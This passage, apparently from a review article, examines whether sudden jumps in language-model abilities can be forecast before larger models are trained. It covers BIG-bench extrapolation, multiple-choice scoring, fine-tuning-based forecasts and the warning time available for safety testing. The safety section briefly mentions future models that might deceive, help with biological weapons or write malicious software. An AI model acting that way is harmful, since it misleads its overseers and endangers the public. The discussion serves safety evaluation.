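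In other cases, more training may not help. One-layer counting models were nearly perfect at the lengths they had trained on, but models of every width failed on longer sequences. The researchers had trained them until they stopped improving on the training task, so the failure looks like a limit of capacity, although in grokking, models can start to generalise long after that point. Berti and colleagues also report that Gu and colleagues found a sharp transition as they increased model size in their experiments with invented biographies.

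Theories of jumps during training are better supported than theories of jumps with model size. *Position* (2025) describes a simplified network, devised by Nam and colleagues, in which each skill improves along an S-shaped curve during training. The S-shape follows from the equations of learning. For model size, Nam and colleagues assume that a network has access to only a fixed number of the most frequent skills, and the jump follows from this assumption. Michaud and colleagues similarly assume that every quantum has the same number of parameters.

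The results on random seeds may not carry over to the largest models either. The addition, counting and grammar tests all require a model to go beyond its training data, and scores on such tests vary more between runs than scores on familiar material. A large model has seen text that resembles most exam questions, which may make its results more consistent. Training GPT-3 two hundred times would be too expensive, so nobody knows whether another run of the same size would also have scored 80 per cent on three-digit addition, or whether some runs of the 13-billion-parameter model would have.

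## Attempts to predict jumps before they happen

Researchers can test whether jumps are unpredictable by fitting a forecast to models that have not yet made a jump and comparing it with the scores of models that have. The test is fair only if the larger models' scores do not influence the forecast, because someone who has seen the whole curve can nearly always find a formula that fits it.

Many published forecasts rely on data from language models that already perform above chance. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) write in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that accurate predictions are possible once existing models have risen above chance and are improving smoothly, and they cite David Owen's 2024 work on benchmark performance as an example. They knew of no method for tasks on which every existing model still scores at chance. Wu and Lo (2024) make a similar point in *U-shaped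 and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* about Owen's approach and others like it, which usually fit an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid to data that already include models past the threshold.

### Filling gaps in BIG-bench

The BIG-bench results allow both an easy and a hard version of the test. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, collected 56,143 results for 51 models from six families. They trained a small neural network to predict each score from the model's family, its number of parameters, the task, and the number of solved examples in the prompt. They then measured how much of the variation in scores the predictions explained:

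R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average score)

Perfect predictions give an R² of 1. Predicting the average score every time gives 0.

| Results withheld | R² | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| A random tenth | 0.95 | 5 |
| A group of families on a group of tasks | 0.86 | 8 |
| The largest GPT-3 | 0.70 | 13 |
| The largest PaLM | 0.15 | 27 |

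In the first row, the tasks that the 2022 survey classed as emergent were almost as predictable as the others, with an R² of 0.94 against 0.95. Modified arithmetic, a standard example of a sudden jump, was among the most predictable tasks. Ye and colleagues think this is because the network was trained on other records that contained the same jump. For example, a model that does well with two solved examples in the prompt will probably do well with three.

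The last two rows are closer to the problem a developer faces. For the largest PaLM, the network did little better than predicting the average score, although it had been trained on results from smaller PaLM models and large models from other families. Of the survey's 67 emergent tasks, 25 first rose above chance on this model. But the poor R² covers all tasks together, so it does not show that the emergent ones were the cause.

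The failure was partly due to the method, because the original network had fitted the smaller models' results too closely to extrapolate well. R² rose to 0.57 when the researchers used a tenth of the PaLM results to choose between versions of the network, without training on them, and to 0.68 when they trained on that tenth.

The network also predicted some jumps that never happened. Ye and colleagues found these false alarms by looking at cases with especially poor predictions, so how often they occur is unknown.

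### Forecasts from very low success rates

Hu and colleagues made several forecasts, including the emoji film one, by sampling answers until one was correct. They had more success with HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, where a computer can check each attempt by running it. They again withheld their 2.4-billion-parameter model.

| Training data | Forecast from a single line | Forecast from a curve for each problem | Actual success rate |
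|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 6.55% | 5.99% | 5.99% |
| Code and general text | 5.19% | 4.40% | 4.28% |

Separate curves help because the problems differ in difficulty. For problems so hard that the small models gave too few correct answers to fit a curve, Hu and colleagues used the loss on the correct answer. They used easier problems to work out how loss related to the success rate, then predicted the larger model's loss and converted it into a success rate. This is a modest example of the smooth metric Jason Wei had asked for, one that helps predict the score people care about.

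The same approach was less successful on eight BIG-bench tasks with deliberately unusual patterns, such as dates in an unfamiliar format. On five of them, success rates rose faster and faster as the models grew, instead of following the straight-line law that had worked for the emoji films. Hu and colleagues call this "accelerated emergence". On the other three, one or two of the smallest models had no successes in 100,000 attempts, which left too few points to judge the shape of the curve.

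The need for many steps in an answer does not explain sudden jumps. If each step follows the straight-line law, the steps that improve fastest soon stop causing errors, and progress slows because it then depends on the step that improves most slowly.

Hu and colleagues suggest instead that a model may contain several mechanisms, or circuits, any of which can solve the task. A circuit that is useless in small models may improve quickly and overtake the others. Take two invented circuits whose success rates are exp(−8 / N^0.1) and exp(−40 / N^0.6), where N is the model's size relative to the smallest model:

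| Relative size | First circuit | Second circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | almost 0 |
| 10 | 0.17% | 0.004% |
| 100 | 0.64% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 1.8% | 53% |

At the two smallest model sizes, nearly all the successes come from the first circuit. A laboratory that measured the success rates at those sizes perfectly and extrapolated from them would predict 1.8 per cent for the largest model, but the true rate is at least 53 per cent. More sampling would not fix this error, because it comes from assuming that the same mechanism will keep producing most of the successes.

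The evidence for such circuits is thin. Each task had only 20 questions, and the researchers used a curve with four adjustable numbers, which will usually fit a few points better than a line with two. They call their check of the idea superficial. They also fitted the curves to existing results, so the accelerating tasks are not examples of successful prediction.

The sampling method does not work for multiple-choice tests either. A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, and these lucky answers hide any small improvement.

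### The probability of the wrong options

Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict because they depend on how the model divides probability among the incorrect options. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. If the other three options have 0.2 each, the model answers correctly, but if one of them has 0.6, it answers incorrectly. Even a perfect forecast of the correct option's probability would not be enough to predict whether the model answers correctly.

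In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues tested five families of open models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and calculated how closely the score on each question followed training compute.

ARC Challenge is a set of science questions. On about 90 per cent of them, the logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to the correct answer, out of everything it could write, had a correlation with compute above 0.75. Dividing the probability by the total for the listed options, as most multiple-choice scoring does, reduced that share of questions to about 40 per cent. Converting the result to a Brier score changed little, but converting it to accuracy weakened the correlations further.

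The division makes performance much harder to predict because wrong answers can become more probable too. A small model might give 4 per cent of its total probability to the correct option and 3 per cent to the only plausible wrong one, with the rest going to text that isn't on the list. The correct option then has 57 per cent of the probability on the list. If a larger model gives the two options 8 and 10 per cent, the correct option's share falls to 44 per cent and the model gets the question wrong, even though the correct option's total probability has doubled.

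Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options tend to rise together. But for any given probability of the correct option, the probability of the incorrect ones could vary by several orders of magnitude. These variations don't cancel out over many questions, because accuracy depends on which option has the highest probability on each question.

The three researchers behind the 2023 "mirage" critique all worked on this paper, which qualifies their earlier advice. The Brier score can make a jump look gradual, but it does not restore the predictability lost when the calculation includes the wrong options. They suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question, but leave whether this is possible to future work. Their results are correlations among existing models, which explain why such forecasts are difficult but do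 not show that the forecasts must fail.

### Easy and hard questions

Wu and Lo tried to forecast multiple-choice scores by sorting the questions by difficulty. They tested 56 open models on MMLU and five BIG-bench tasks. A model's score on a question was −(1 − p)², where p is the correct option's share of the probability the model gave to the listed options, so higher is better. They called a question hard if models below the emergence threshold scored badly on it, and easy if those models scored well.

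As models grew, scores on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while scores on the easiest questions rose, fell and then rose again. Below the threshold, the two trends roughly cancelled out, which kept the average flat. The average began to climb at about the point where scores on the easiest questions began to rise again.

Wu and Lo suggest that models first learn a plausible but wrong way to answer the hard questions. Their example is a question about where heat *doesn't* flow according to the second law of thermodynamics. They say small models overlooked the negation and favoured the option that would be right without it. But those models gave that option an average probability of 0.29, the same as another wrong option, so the example only weakly supports the explanation.

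The sorting itself could produce some of the pattern. Imagine three models that know nothing about the subject but prefer option A more strongly as they grow. If each letter is correct equally often, their scores are:

| Invented model | Probability of A | Score when A is correct | Score when A is wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 25% | −0.56 | −0.56 | −0.56 |
| Second | 40% | −0.36 | −0.64 | −0.57 |
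| Third | 55% | −0.20 | −0.72 | −0.59 |

Sorting the questions by these models' scores would put those whose correct answer is A in the easy group. With scale, the easy questions would seem to get easier and the hard ones harder, while the average score would barely change. If a larger model then learned the subject and lost its preference for A, scores on the hard questions would rise, and scores on the easy ones might fall at first.

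The two sample questions in the paper fit this account. Small models gave D the lowest probability on both, and D was the correct answer to the hard one. Two questions are weak evidence, but shuffling the answer options would be a simple way to test the account.

Wu and Lo divided the questions into three groups by difficulty. Using only models below the threshold, they fitted one curve to the easiest group and another to the hardest. They extended both curves, averaged them and converted the result to accuracy to get a forecast. On MMLU, this method predicted a steep rise that a sigmoid curve missed. On BIG-bench arithmetic, the sigmoid did reasonably well but missed the acceleration.

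The forecast was only partly blind, because Wu and Lo set each threshold by hand after looking at where accuracy rose. For the easy questions, they also chose a curve that could rise, fall and rise again, a pattern they had already seen in the data. This curve was a fifth-degree polynomial. Such curves tend to turn sharply up or down beyond the points they were fitted to, so a steep rise in the forecast is weaker evidence for the method than it looks. A stricter test would fix the method first and then apply it to a task on which no model had yet beaten chance.

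### Fine-tuning small models

Snell and colleagues came closest to such a test. They found that a model fine-tuned on a task rises above chance at a higher pre-training loss, and so at a smaller scale, than a model that only sees a few examples in its prompt. More fine-tuning data moves this point towards weaker models. Researchers can therefore measure how the point moves as they reduce the data, and extrapolate to the few examples that fit in a prompt.

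The forecast uses two formulas:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

E = k × (log D)^α + C

Here L is the model's pre-training loss and D is the number of fine-tuning examples. The score stays at B, roughly chance level, until the loss drops below E, and then rises in a straight line with slope A. The second formula describes how E changes with the amount of data, with constants k, α and C fitted to the results.

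The researchers used checkpoints from the open OpenLLaMA models. They fitted the formulas to the model with 3 billion parameters and withheld those with 7 and 13 billion. The tests were MMLU, GSM8K (maths problems), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical). On all four, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the loss at which the larger models rose above chance.

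They then removed the later checkpoints of the small model to see how early a forecast could succeed. The table compares the training compute of the most capable model used in the forecast with that of the first model to beat chance.

| Test | Increase in compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3-fold |
| GSM8K | 3.9-fold |
| CoLA | 2.3-fold |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9-fold |

The GSM8K result is less secure than the others. Snell and colleagues counted the earliest successful forecast, but a later one, made with more data, narrowly failed. Three of the small model's checkpoints had also technically passed the threshold already, though with accuracy below 3 per cent. Always giving the most common answer in the training data would have scored 2.6 per cent.

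These are still the best forecasts of a jump among the studies here, because the small models showed almost no ability on the tests when prompted in the usual way. However, the researchers compared several versions of the second formula on the same four tests, so a new task would be a harder test of the formula.

They also applied the method to APPS, a set of difficult programming problems on which even the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 was only 0.16 per cent accurate. They predicted that a LLaMA 2 model would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. No model of that size was available to test the prediction. The loss at which they expected success to begin was only about 0.15 below the 70-billion model's loss, so an error of 0.1, which would have counted as a success on the earlier tests, would be two thirds of that gap.

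Snell and colleagues do not know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It may speed up a change that more pre-training would have caused anyway, or it may bring out an ability the model already has. They also warn that it may help less with tasks that combine many skills, such as those given to AI agents.

### How often trends hold

Success on four tests is weak evidence of success on tasks in general. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. Scores on only 18 of them (39 per cent) closely followed a simple law in which performance is a linear function of some transformation of the loss.

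The other 28 tasks fell into five groups: those where larger models did worse, those where scores rose and fell, those with very noisy scores, those with no visible trend, and those with sudden breakthroughs. The 61 per cent covers all five groups, so it is not an estimate of how often abilities emerge. The 39 per cent is not the success rate of actual forecasts, because Lourie and colleagues judged how well a law fitted existing results, and a law that fits those can still fail for a larger model.

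The experimental setup can also change a trend. Ten of the tasks appeared in a second study, and Lourie and colleagues show three on which the results differed noticeably. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in the first study but followed a regular trend in the second, perhaps partly because the first study used fewer answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, scores showed no trend in the second study, apparently because its models were too similar in loss. Some of the 28 irregular tasks might look regular with a wider range of models or a different test format.

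Predictions based on loss also depend on the text used to measure it. When researchers measured loss on the web collection C4, models trained on another web collection, RedPajama, seemed to improve sooner on the reading test CoQA than models trained on C4. The order reversed when they measured loss on computer code. A forecaster who compares training datasets by loss could therefore choose the wrong dataset by measuring loss on the wrong text.

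Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice and expect that better methods may help. The more recent *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) is not much more optimistic, saying that good metrics can reduce the irregularity but not remove it. It adds that forecasting task scores involves the same difficulties as tuning the training run, and that these build up across several stages of training and many different tests.

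### How far ahead the forecasts reach

The successful forecasts of jumps all extend only a short way beyond the models used to make them. The table compares the withheld models with the largest ones used to make each forecast. For Hu and colleagues' models, the increase in compute follows from their rule of training on up to 20 tokens per parameter.

| Forecast | Increase in compute | Error |
|---|---|---|
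| Hu and colleagues, programming | 2.6-fold | under 3% of the success rate |
| Hu and colleagues, emoji films | 2.6-fold | 9 or 19% of the success rate |
| Snell and colleagues, four tests | 1.9- to 4.3-fold | under 0.1 in loss |
| Ye and colleagues, largest PaLM | 9-fold | 27 percentage points |
| Ye and colleagues, largest GPT-3 | 14-fold | 13 percentage points |

The methods differ and their errors are in different units, so the table does not prove that predicting further ahead caused the larger errors. Still, a method that can predict only about four times ahead in scale could not have used the second-largest GPT-3 or PaLM model to predict the largest model's performance.

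OpenAI reported a forecast for GPT-4 across a much larger gap in compute. According to Snell and colleagues, OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's task results from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. Those models had already begun to succeed at the tasks, which makes prediction much easier. Hu and colleagues add that OpenAI did not publish its method and acknowledged that it still could not predict some abilities.

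Charts of record scores over time are a poor substitute for such tests. Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 1 to 60 per cent in six months. The two records may come from different companies, with different training data, methods of further training and software around the model. The rise may well have surprised people, and a forecast published beforehand would show whether they should have expected it. But nobody could work out from the rise how steeply scores increase with scale, because scale was only one of many things that changed.

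### Warning time for safety tests

Prediction matters for safety because tests and safeguards take time to prepare. Snell and colleagues mention that future models might be able to deceive, help with biological weapons and write malicious software. If every existing model fails a test of such an ability, the results give policymakers no reason to expect the next model to pass. That model could then be in use before anyone has decided what to do about it.

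Continuous metrics sometimes give the warning that critics of emergence would expect. Hu and colleagues measured progress on the emoji film task in models far too small to get a useful score. But Snell and colleagues still found a sudden rise on MMLU and CommonsenseQA when they scored models by the probability of the correct answer. On tasks where improvement accelerates, extrapolating from a smooth early trend can also greatly underestimate later performance.

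A continuous metric also helps only if someone is already measuring the ability. Hu and colleagues needed problems whose answers a computer could check. Snell and colleagues needed a test and, in many of the fits that mattered most, a few hundred training examples of the same task, so neither method can warn of an ability that nobody has thought to test. For a dangerous ability, collecting the training examples might be risky, and fine-tuning on them would produce a model better at the dangerous task.

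A false alarm, such as when Ye and colleagues' network predicted jumps that never came, leads to unnecessary tests and perhaps a delay. Missing a jump is more serious, because a developer could then release a dangerous model without safeguards. Safety testers therefore have reason to act on forecasts that are too uncertain for a developer deciding how to spend a training budget.

They can also shorten the distance a forecast has to cover. A large model's checkpoints often perform much like smaller models with the same loss. If a new model will use 14 times as much compute as the last one, testing it each time the compute doubles would give testers three chances to notice a change before training ends. Each forecast would then need to cover only a doubling of compute, which is close to the shortest distance in Snell and colleagues' results. Testers would have to fine-tune the checkpoints as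 well as prompt them, because fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting does not.
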